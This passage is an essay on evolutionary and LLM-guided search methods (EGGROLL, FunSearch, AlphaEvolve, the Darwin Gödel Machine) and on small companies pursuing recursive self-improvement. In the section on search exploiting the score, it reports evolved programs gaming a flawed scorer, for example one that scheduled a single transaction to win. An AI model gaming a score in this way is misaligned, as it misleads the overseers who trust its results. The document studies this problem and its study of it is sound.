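An evolution strategy has a more modest purpose, which is to train a network whose structure people have already chosen. It keeps one network and makes *N* copies of it, adding small random changes to the parameters, the numbers that determine what the network does. It scores the copies and shifts the original towards the changes that did well:

new parameters = old parameters + *α* × (1/*N*) × the sum of (score × change) over all copies

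Here *α* sets the size of the step. Qiu and colleagues first rescale the scores to average zero, so the network moves towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The method dates from the 1970s. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used it on games and control tasks, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions.

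The sum is a rough estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the expected error of this estimate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. For a block of *m* × *n* parameters, *N* random directions, and a score that changes in a straight line, the expected squared error is about (*mn* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the gradient. A block in a medium-sized language model may be 4,096 by 4,096. For a block that size, an evolution strategy would need about 17 million random directions before the error was no larger than the gradient, whereas backpropagation calculates the gradient directly.

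*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for large populations. It builds each random change from two short lists of numbers, so the copies can share most of their arithmetic. For models with a billion parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. The simpler changes add very little error, 0.098 per cent for the block above.

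Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch. Their largest population had 1,048,576 members and ran on a single chip, while the largest in the 2017 work had 1,440. The model ended up slightly better at predicting the next character than a network of similar size trained with backpropagation on equally large batches of text. Its uncertainty was about the same as choosing among 10.6 equally likely characters, compared with 12 for the other network. But training it took around 180 times as many chip-hours. The two networks also had different designs, and the one trained with backpropagation used a basic form of gradient descent that developers seldom choose for language models. The result is good evidence that evolution can train a language model from scratch, but it gives little reason to prefer evolution where backpropagation works.

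The more impressive results start from models that somebody else has already trained.

| Work | Starting point | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Random parameters | Predicting text | 3.40 bits of uncertainty per character, against 3.58 with backpropagation |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Trained model, 14 billion parameters | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | From 7 to 33 per cent correct |
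| Qiu and colleagues | Trained model, 3 billion parameters | Countdown arithmetic puzzles | From 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, against at most 32.5 with reinforcement learning |
| Kaya and Hashemi | Trained models, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | School mathematics problems | 2.9 to 14.1 percentage points better than EGGROLL in the same time |

Kaya and Hashemi got their improvement by testing each random change once instead of twice and comparing its score with the average score of the others. Their paper dates from September 2026, so the method is still developing quickly. A small team could also afford it. The run with 14 billion parameters took 32 chips for 12 hours, which would cost less than $800 at $2 per chip-hour.

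But Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per round to improve models with billions of parameters, far too few to estimate the gradient accurately. The most likely reason is that the trained models already had most of the necessary ability and needed only a small change to use it. When training from scratch, however, Sarkar and colleagues found that large populations were critical and that a population of two did much worse. The successes with trained models are therefore weak evidence about whether evolution could have produced those models in the first place.

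### Why more computing power was not enough

Koza expected faster chips to transform genetic programming. He estimated that an 80-hour run would take less than an hour a decade later and less than a minute two decades later. Chips did improve, but eight years after Koza's forecast, Yampolskiy still found no evolved program worth an hour of a programmer's time. He listed six possible explanations. The programmers might be incompetent, their algorithms might leave out part of real evolution, the simulated worlds might be too simple, or the computers might be too slow. Evolution might be unable to improve software by small steps. Darwin's theory might also be incomplete, but he would consider that only after ruling out the other explanations.

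He favoured the explanation that computers were too slow, and compared evolution with neural networks. Researchers described artificial neurons in 1943, yet as late as 2010 it was reasonable to ask why they worked so badly. The reason turned out to be mostly a shortage of data and computing power. EGGROLL gives this comparison some support, because modern chips and one shortcut made an old method useful for large models.

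Yet in his conclusion Yampolskiy gives a different reason: working programs are scattered through an enormous space with no path of small improvements between them. The two reasons differ on how much more computing power would help. Neural networks could use the extra power because backpropagation nearly always shows them which way to improve. A search without such guidance is like the search for the all-or-nothing string. The experiments fit the second reason better. Evolution made progress when it had a graded score, whether from Avida's list of tasks, POET's gradually harder courses or predicting the next character in a text, and it levelled off when the supply of new challenges ran out.

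Yampolskiy doubted that overly simple environments were the problem, since the Internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already very complex. Ray's attempt to use the Internet suggests that complexity alone is not enough, because even in a complex world a simple organism can gain nothing from becoming slightly cleverer.

Renting more chips would therefore not be enough for the three researchers. They would also need a way to keep generating problems slightly too hard for their networks, across everything a general AI has to learn, and neither Clune nor Stanley had one. If all that is missing is a single idea, whoever finds it could use it on existing chips immediately, and progress might be sudden. But if each new kind of problem needs its own simulator and scoring method, the work would grow with the number of subjects, and a large organisation could do far more of it than three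 people.

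## Experiments in which a language model writes the mutations

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues had a language model write the mutations in FunSearch, a system they tested on open problems in mathematics. FunSearch found better answers to some of these problems than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same kind of search to larger programs.

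### How the loop works

FunSearch needs a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to score, such as the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three of them lie on a line. A line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so no computer could try every possible set.

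The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line. Only the function that sets the priorities evolves, and at first it gives every point the same one. FunSearch then repeats five steps:

1. A database stores every working program with its score. It keeps the programs in separate groups, called islands, that evolve independently.
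2. FunSearch picks an island at random and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It puts the two programs into a prompt, the worse one first, and adds the opening line of a third, empty function.
4. The language model writes the third function.
5. Another computer runs the new program and calculates its score. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid answers, and adds the rest to the island.

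Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island, so one dead end doesn't hold up the whole search. AlphaEvolve works similarly but can edit a whole codebase. It uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions.

FunSearch generated on the order of a million new programs to get its results. In eight dimensions it found a valid set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs found one that large. A related problem is how fast the largest sets grow with the number of dimensions. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program it had evolved and noticed a symmetry. When they restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, the bound rose to 2.2202, so most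 of the gain came after people had narrowed the search.

### Better mutations, but the same need for a score

FunSearch also improved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. The evolved rule does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise picks a bin that will have more room left, because small gaps tend to stay empty. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for the common rule.

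Suppose that adding such a condition to a program takes 30 new characters. If a random editor chooses each one from 100 possibilities, its chance of writing that condition in one step is one in 10^60. Smaller steps would seldom help, because an incomplete condition usually causes an error. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so it can often write a sensible condition in one step. Older genetic programming also relied on people to decide which mutations to allow for each kind of problem, and a language model largely removes the need for this.

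The model doesn't have to understand the problem deeply. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought their model used little context about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid code with an occasional interesting idea. Selection then kept the ideas that worked.

These experiments require a score that a machine can compute. Language models also write plausible nonsense, and the scoring program keeps it out of the population. People could not judge the programs fast enough. At one minute each, a million programs would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The score should also reward partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded the search for mathematical proofs because it was unclear how to score a proof that was nearly right.

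Somebody therefore still has to supply the test, as in the earlier experiments. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, outside customers provide working code and their own measures of success. Those measures can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

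### What AlphaEvolve achieved

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents the new method as an improvement on the best one previously known for complex 4×4 matrices. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent, or roughly ten problems.

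Mathematicians can check these answers for themselves, but they cannot check most of the claims about Google's own operations.

| Result | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|
| 4×4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications | Anyone, by working through the algebra |
| 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, a new record | Anyone with the coordinates |
| A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing worldwide | Only Google reports it |
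| A kernel (a heavily used routine) that runs 23 per cent faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1 per cent | Only Google reports it |
| 20 per cent less surplus writing of data in Spanner, Google's database (2026) | Only Google reports it |
| Training at twice the speed for a model at the payments company Klarna (2026) | Google reports it for its customer |

The last two results come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May. According to the update, engineers were by then regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Outside computing, it helped a neural network find workable settings for an electricity grid in more than 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. The update also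 credits it with helping to solve some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The update lists only successes chosen by the developer and doesn't count failures, so it gives no success rate.

The kernel is the result most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and shortened Gemini's training. Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut the training time by only 1 per cent, which means the kernel had accounted for about 5 per cent of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that 5 per cent. If every round of improvement by AlphaEvolve cut the training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds.

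Savings like these also favour whoever already has the most computers. A saving of 0.7 per cent frees an enormous amount of computing at Google, but less than one chip for a team that rents a hundred.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve, the program that improves other programs stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their group included Jeff Clune, who later co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. They named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so the group replaced them with tests.

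They started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. It had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round went as follows:

1. The system chose a parent from an archive of agents. It favoured those that scored well and had few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent's model read the records of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
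3. The parent added the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent took a coding test. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had evolved better editing tools and a procedure for attempting a task several times and having another model choose the best attempt.

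Some of this gain carried over to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, without having evolved on it. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. The system had scored its Polyglot agents on just 50 tasks. The best one got 38 per cent on those tasks but 7 points less on the full test. A drop like this is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

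In a second version of the experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements in coding could not help with later rounds. That version improved early but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying one kept improving. Improvements therefore did help to produce further improvements, at least for 80 rounds.

The loop never changed the language model, the rules for choosing parents, or the benchmark. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model fees. The resulting agent did about as well as the best verified open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best private ones. Zhang and colleagues did not know whether a longer run would have overtaken those.

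In later systems, more of the loop can change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools during a task. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought gains in several domains.

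In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Huawei let one agent revise its choice of parents, memory, diagnostic tools and methods of revision while it worked. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, the agent beat every competing search system in their tests, and its average score was 20.5 per cent higher than that of EvoX, which evolves only parts of its strategy. But people still set the task, the scoring program and the number of attempts, and the agent made its revisions within a single task.

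AgentDiscover gives the language model the most control. It has no built-in strategy for choosing parents, so a coding agent decides which earlier attempts to look at and what to try next. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, calculate that its programs would have won seven past programming contests against human competitors. They argue that in a system like this, a stronger model improves the search as well as the candidates. If so, each new generation of models would bring both improvements, first to the company that trained it.

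### How much the evolution contributes

These systems have many parts, and their developers have seldom checked whether a much simpler method would do as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two simple methods. In the first, they had a language model write many programs independently and kept the best. In the second, they had the model write a batch of programs, showed it a random selection of those that ran, and had it write another batch. The second method doesn't favour programs with high scores, so it has almost none of the selection that defines an evolutionary algorithm.

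They compared both simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025), and with AIDE, a system for machine learning competitions. The table shows the number of tasks on which each simple method did at least as well as the evolutionary system.

| Tasks | Limit for each task | Evolutionary system | Independent programs | Repeated batches |
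|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's set | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation tasks | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a fourth test, the methods designed ways of using a small language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. All the automatic searches did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. They had chosen designs that scored well by chance on a small set of questions, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new ones.

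Human input often mattered more than the search method. On one of the mathematical problems, where a lower number is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

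The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues had a similar experience when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Gideoni and colleagues cite their observation that a good formulation, or a mention of the right theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve made progress or got stuck.

The comparison has weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve on each mathematical problem, and they couldn't test AlphaEvolve because Google keeps its code private. On the touching-spheres problem, AlphaEvolve's published result of 593 is far ahead of the 438 that both simple methods reached and the 402 that ShinkaEvolve reached. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so nobody can tell how much its evolutionary design contributed. Still, Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a similar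 result from a 2026 comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which none of 30 fixed search strategies reliably beat a simple one.

On many of these problems, removing most of the selection made little difference, because the language model could already write good solutions. The successes of LLM-guided evolution may therefore be better evidence of what language models can do than of what evolution can do, which would make them weaker support for the evolutionary scenario.

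### When the search exploits the score

A search finds whatever scores highly, which may not be what its designers wanted. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, came across a clear example while comparing three evolutionary systems, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 rounds a run, always with the same language model. The tasks were two geometry problems, scheduling work for language models, planning data transfers, and scheduling database transactions.

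Researchers usually judge such systems from one run, or at most three. Oved and colleagues found that this can lead them to pick the wrong system. When the task was planning data transfers, EvoX ranked last of the three systems when judged from one run but first when judged from 40. The best split of a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs varied with the system and the task.

In database scheduling, each program had to arrange 100 transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, but it scheduled only one transaction. The scoring program checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three workloads. EvoX scheduled every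 transaction and had the lowest score, 4,386.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme shortcut, and they distort even the comparison based on a single run, where AdaEvolve has the highest average, 4,766. If both runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both rivals' averages.

More searching makes this problem worse. If one run in 20 finds a flaw in the score, ten runs have a 40 per cent chance of finding it and 40 runs have 87 per cent. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found exploitable flaws in several scoring programs that earlier work had used.

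Even when the score is correct, evolution can produce a method that is too specialised to the problems it was scored on. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve methods for playing games with hidden information, such as poker. One evolved method ranked among the top three on all 18 test games. But AlphaEvolve had used only four of them during the search, and had added complicated features that mainly helped on those four. When Li and colleagues stripped the method down to three basic ideas, it became much worse on those four games but slightly better on the others.

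The three researchers in the story would face both problems on a far larger scale. Checking that a schedule contains all 100 transactions takes one line of code, yet that line was mistakenly left out of the test. A test of general intelligence would have to cover a whole simulated world. After months of searching, a sudden rise in the scores could mean that the networks had learned to think or that they had found a bug in the simulator.

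### Whether the gains compound

With a fixed model and a fixed score, progress tends to level off. On database scheduling, AdaEvolve gained nothing after about 40 of its 200 rounds, and on one task EvoX did best with runs of only 60 rounds. In the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, different methods often reached the same limit, and people had to reformulate the problem to get past it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence for compounding, but many of its improvements were better ways of using the same model, such as editing a few lines at a time or making several attempts. There may be few such improvements left to find.

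A better model can raise the limit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their best SWE-bench agent, the score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent with no further evolution. The newer model scored only 19 per cent with the original two tools, so the evolved code mattered too. But the code was also useful with models it had not evolved with, so if it became public, whoever had the strongest model could gain the most from it.

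For a small team, the hardest step would be to evolve the language model itself. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training one takes so much computation. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run the size of Google's PaLM in 2022 would cost about $3.5 million. If every candidate needed a run of that size, $650 million would pay for fewer than 200 candidates, little more than twice the number of agents the Darwin Gödel Machine produced in one run. A team could test its ideas on much smaller models, but those ideas might not work on large ones.

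Using a model that someone else has trained is cheap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), a group of four, studied how many ones can fit in a grid if no three rows and three columns may meet in nine ones. Using OpenEvolve and rented models, they settled three open cases and set lower bounds for 41 others. Each case cost between $15 and $30, so all 51 that they tried cost at most about $1,500.

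A few people can now do a lot with language models, but they depend heavily on the companies that supply the models. Bhan and colleagues found that cheap models could design a basic program, but the last improvements needed a more advanced one, Claude Opus 4.6. Their search succeeded without any further training because Google and Anthropic had already paid to train the models. Those companies can use the same published methods with newer models that they have not yet released.

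Outsiders have also copied the method, releasing OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve within months of AlphaEvolve's announcement. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another free version and reports that this version equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Secrecy can delay such copying. Google had been using a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve in its data centres for more than a year before it announced the system. It reported mostly modest savings in computing and training time from that private lead, rather than a sudden rise in general ability.

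## What small teams have built

Jeff Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, is deliberately trying to do what the three researchers in the story do by luck. It had about 20 people in April 2026, four months after its founding, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, had been chief scientist at Salesforce, and another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, had led research on open-endedness at Google DeepMind. GV (formerly Google Ventures), one of Recursive's lead investors, lists eight founders and says four employees worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

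In May, Recursive announced $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes its plan to reach superintelligence through AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company wants to automate AI research first, then other sciences.

In July, when Recursive employed about 25 people, it committed $410 million to a multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill* (2026) quotes Socher as caring "less about headcount and more about agent count", and reports that the company expects later contracts to be larger. At $2 per chip-hour, $410 million would keep about 23,000 chips running for a year, or nearly 1,000 for each employee. Recursive's investors include GV and the chipmakers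 Nvidia and AMD, so several of the largest companies in AI know about the team and will profit if it succeeds.

### Recursive's first results

In June 2026 Recursive published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. The system follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones, much as an evolutionary algorithm does. Recursive tried it on three problems.

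The first problem was to train a small language model for five minutes on a single chip. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had already worked on this together. Recursive's solution reduced the model's uncertainty to 0.9109 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.9372 for the group's best. The second problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a race to train a small model to a fixed standard. The system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. In the third, it sped up 235 kernels and raised their average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit.

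These are real improvements, and Recursive released the resulting code so that others could inspect it, but the publicity makes them sound larger than they are. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026) credits the system with beating "a two-year human leaderboard record". The record on that two-year-old leaderboard was a few weeks old at most. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students had brought the time down to 81.2 seconds that May, as part of a course. Their change saved 0.6 seconds, and Recursive saved 2.2 seconds, between three and four times as much. Competitors had started from 45 minutes in 2024 and had made training about 34 times as fast before Recursive made it another 3 per cent faster.

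Ordinary coding agents have also produced results of this kind. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company left OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to work on a related contest for two weeks. The contest counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change little except the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the network's numbers. The agents cut the number of steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. They used about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000 at the price used earlier, and got this result a month before Recursive published.

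Prime Intellect later ran 18 models on the same contest, 153 runs in all. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best run covered 82 per cent of the distance from the starting program to the human record. Human competitors had meanwhile lowered that record to about 2,600 steps, judging by the published percentages.

Recursive chose its problems because they had clear scores, quick experiments and little random variation. Every successful search in the previous two sections needed the same conditions, and agents have done much worse without them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt reached 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished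 papers, and the original researchers rejected both results. The agents had dropped their best ideas within the first day. Neither test included Recursive's system, which might do better, but so far its published successes are on problems that somebody else had already defined and scored.

The system started from a plain program and beat the group's best result on the first problem, but Recursive admits that the system's ideas may have come from published tricks the underlying language models had already learned. Those models presumably belonged to other companies, since Recursive had not yet released one.

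### Flint

Recursive's first model, Flint, came out on 21 October 2026. It writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop, with 40 billion parameters, of which it uses only 2.5 billion for each piece of text. In *Introducing Flint*, Recursive says that a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months, and that the company's research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part.

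The Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them in use at a time, and tried others until it found one that should run faster. It compressed a part of the network that developers usually leave alone, then trained the compressed model to learn from the uncompressed one. The compressed model's scores ended within 0.7 points of the original's.

How much outsiders have confirmed varies from claim to claim.

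| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Flint runs on a laptop and handles ordinary coding requests | *Wired*, which tried it for several days |
| The Eureka Machine's code makes Flint 55 per cent faster on Nvidia's small computers | Nvidia, an investor in Recursive |
| 74.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified | Recursive |
| AI made or improved almost every stage of the work | Recursive |

The account of *Wired*'s trial comes from Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), and Nvidia's figure comes from Constantin's *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (2026). Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* notes that neither Nvidia nor Ollama, which distributes the model, cites any independent measurement of its coding ability. Recursive has since released Flint 1.1. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports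 that Flint 1.1 completes 93.5 per cent of tasks inside Claude Code, up from 67 per cent, but this is also the company's own figure.

If the SWE-bench score is right, Flint is about level with the largest labs' models from fourteen months earlier. OpenAI reported 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025. The comparison favours Flint, because the tasks come from public software projects and a later model has had more chances to see the answers. Still, a team of a few dozen built a model that runs on a laptop and scores close to a former frontier model. Flint never led the field, and Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than the large closed models.

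Flint also falls short of what its makers mean by self-improvement. According to NDTV, Socher says that one AI improving another is only improvement, and that self-improvement requires automating the whole cycle of having ideas, carrying them out and checking them. In a 2026 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher also distinguished self-improvement from short optimisation runs like the five-minute contest. For gains to compound, a model like Flint would have to make the Eureka Machine better at producing its successor. Recursive describes that as the goal and Flint as the starting point.

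### Rivals with the same idea

Other companies are doing work similar to Recursive's. Sakana AI, which made ShinkaEvolve, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026. It had already worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, so Sakana and Recursive share much of their method. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to found Discovery Loop. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has 43 staff and, by its own count, has run more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement. The number of rounds is weak evidence of what they achieved, as the neuron counts were for the CAM-Brain machines.

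In *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), published a week before Flint, the Chinese business site Huxiu counted over $3 billion of investment in such companies within half a year, but found that none had yet built a system that could improve itself without human help. This much money makes it more likely that one of these teams will discover something, and also that others will soon make the same discovery, because the founders come from the same few laboratories and have read one another's papers.

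### One person and a rented model

Individuals have had their best results on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation checks leading entries on puzzles it keeps private, which makes these results more trustworthy than scores that companies report for themselves.

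Jeremy Berman, a programmer working alone, set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024 with LLM-guided evolution, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write small programs for each puzzle. His system scored the programs first by how many example grids they reproduced and then by how many individual squares they got right. In September 2025 he took the record on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, by evolving instructions in plain English instead of code.

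Poetiq, a company of six, passed him that December with a system in which a language model proposes, checks and revises its own solutions. In February 2026 Johan Land, another individual, reached 72.9 per cent by combining several methods, mostly built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. His system cost about $39 a puzzle.

| Entry | Test and score | Rented model | First large lab to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
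| Berman, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, 53.6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | OpenAI's o3, 75.7%, the same month |
| Berman, September 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, 29.4% | Grok 4 (xAI) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 31.1%, two months later |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, 54% | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, about a week later |
| Land, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, 72.9% | Mainly GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, the same month |

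These people built the part around the model. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 alone scored about 16 per cent, and Berman's search added 13 points. Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Land added about 19 to the best score for GPT-5.2. Each gain was roughly as large as the step to the next generation of models, and each lead lasted until that generation arrived. More than once, the small teams then applied their methods to the newer model and led again, but they could never get far ahead of the companies whose models they rented.

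The puzzles are also a narrow test with checkable answers, so solving nearly three-quarters of them does not show that a system can run a laboratory or a business.

### Very small networks

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, built her own model instead of renting one. In October 2025 she published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. The network drafts an answer and revises it repeatedly. "Recursive" refers to this repetition; the network doesn't redesign itself. She reported that it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, better than several language models thousands of times its size, and that training had cost less than $500.

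This is the best recent evidence for Byrnes's view that a good design can replace a great deal of computation, but it isn't strong evidence. She trained the network on ARC puzzles and many altered copies of them, and had to train another version for Sudoku. The network can't process language. When she published, large models already scored higher on both ARC tests, and Grok 4 scored twice as high as her network on the harder one. She designed the network herself and trained it with backpropagation, so evolution played no part in the result.

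### When the frontier becomes affordable

A small team can start from an existing model, because several companies publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). Epoch AI estimates that the best of these open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by about four months. According to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026), Amazon released one such model, Ergo, in December 2026, and it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's internal tasks. Prime Intellect's agents had been using GPT-5.5 seven months earlier.

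Amazon trained Ergo on its own large clusters, but anyone who can rent four of Nvidia's newest chips can run it, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. A small team with a good idea about self-improvement could therefore start a few months behind the frontier at almost no cost.

Training a language model to a given level of performance is also getting cheaper because it takes less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed had been halving about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Other estimates are far higher. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, argued in December 2025 that the gain might be as much as 60-fold a year for developers matching an ability that someone else has already reached. Amazon claims that Ergo is 19.6 times as efficient at predicting code as Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2025. That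 works out to about eightfold a year over the 17 months between the two models, which is between the other estimates, but comparing one pair of models on one kind of text can't establish a trend.

The choice of rate makes a large difference after a few years. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
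|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |

At a threefold gain per year, a well-funded start-up could repeat the run after three years. At 16-fold, one person with savings could. At 60-fold, the run would cost less than $500, which is a reason to doubt that the rate can last that long. The fastest rates may also depend on the large labs, because a latecomer can train on text written by a better model. Small developers may benefit less than these average rates imply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from methods that help only at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly.

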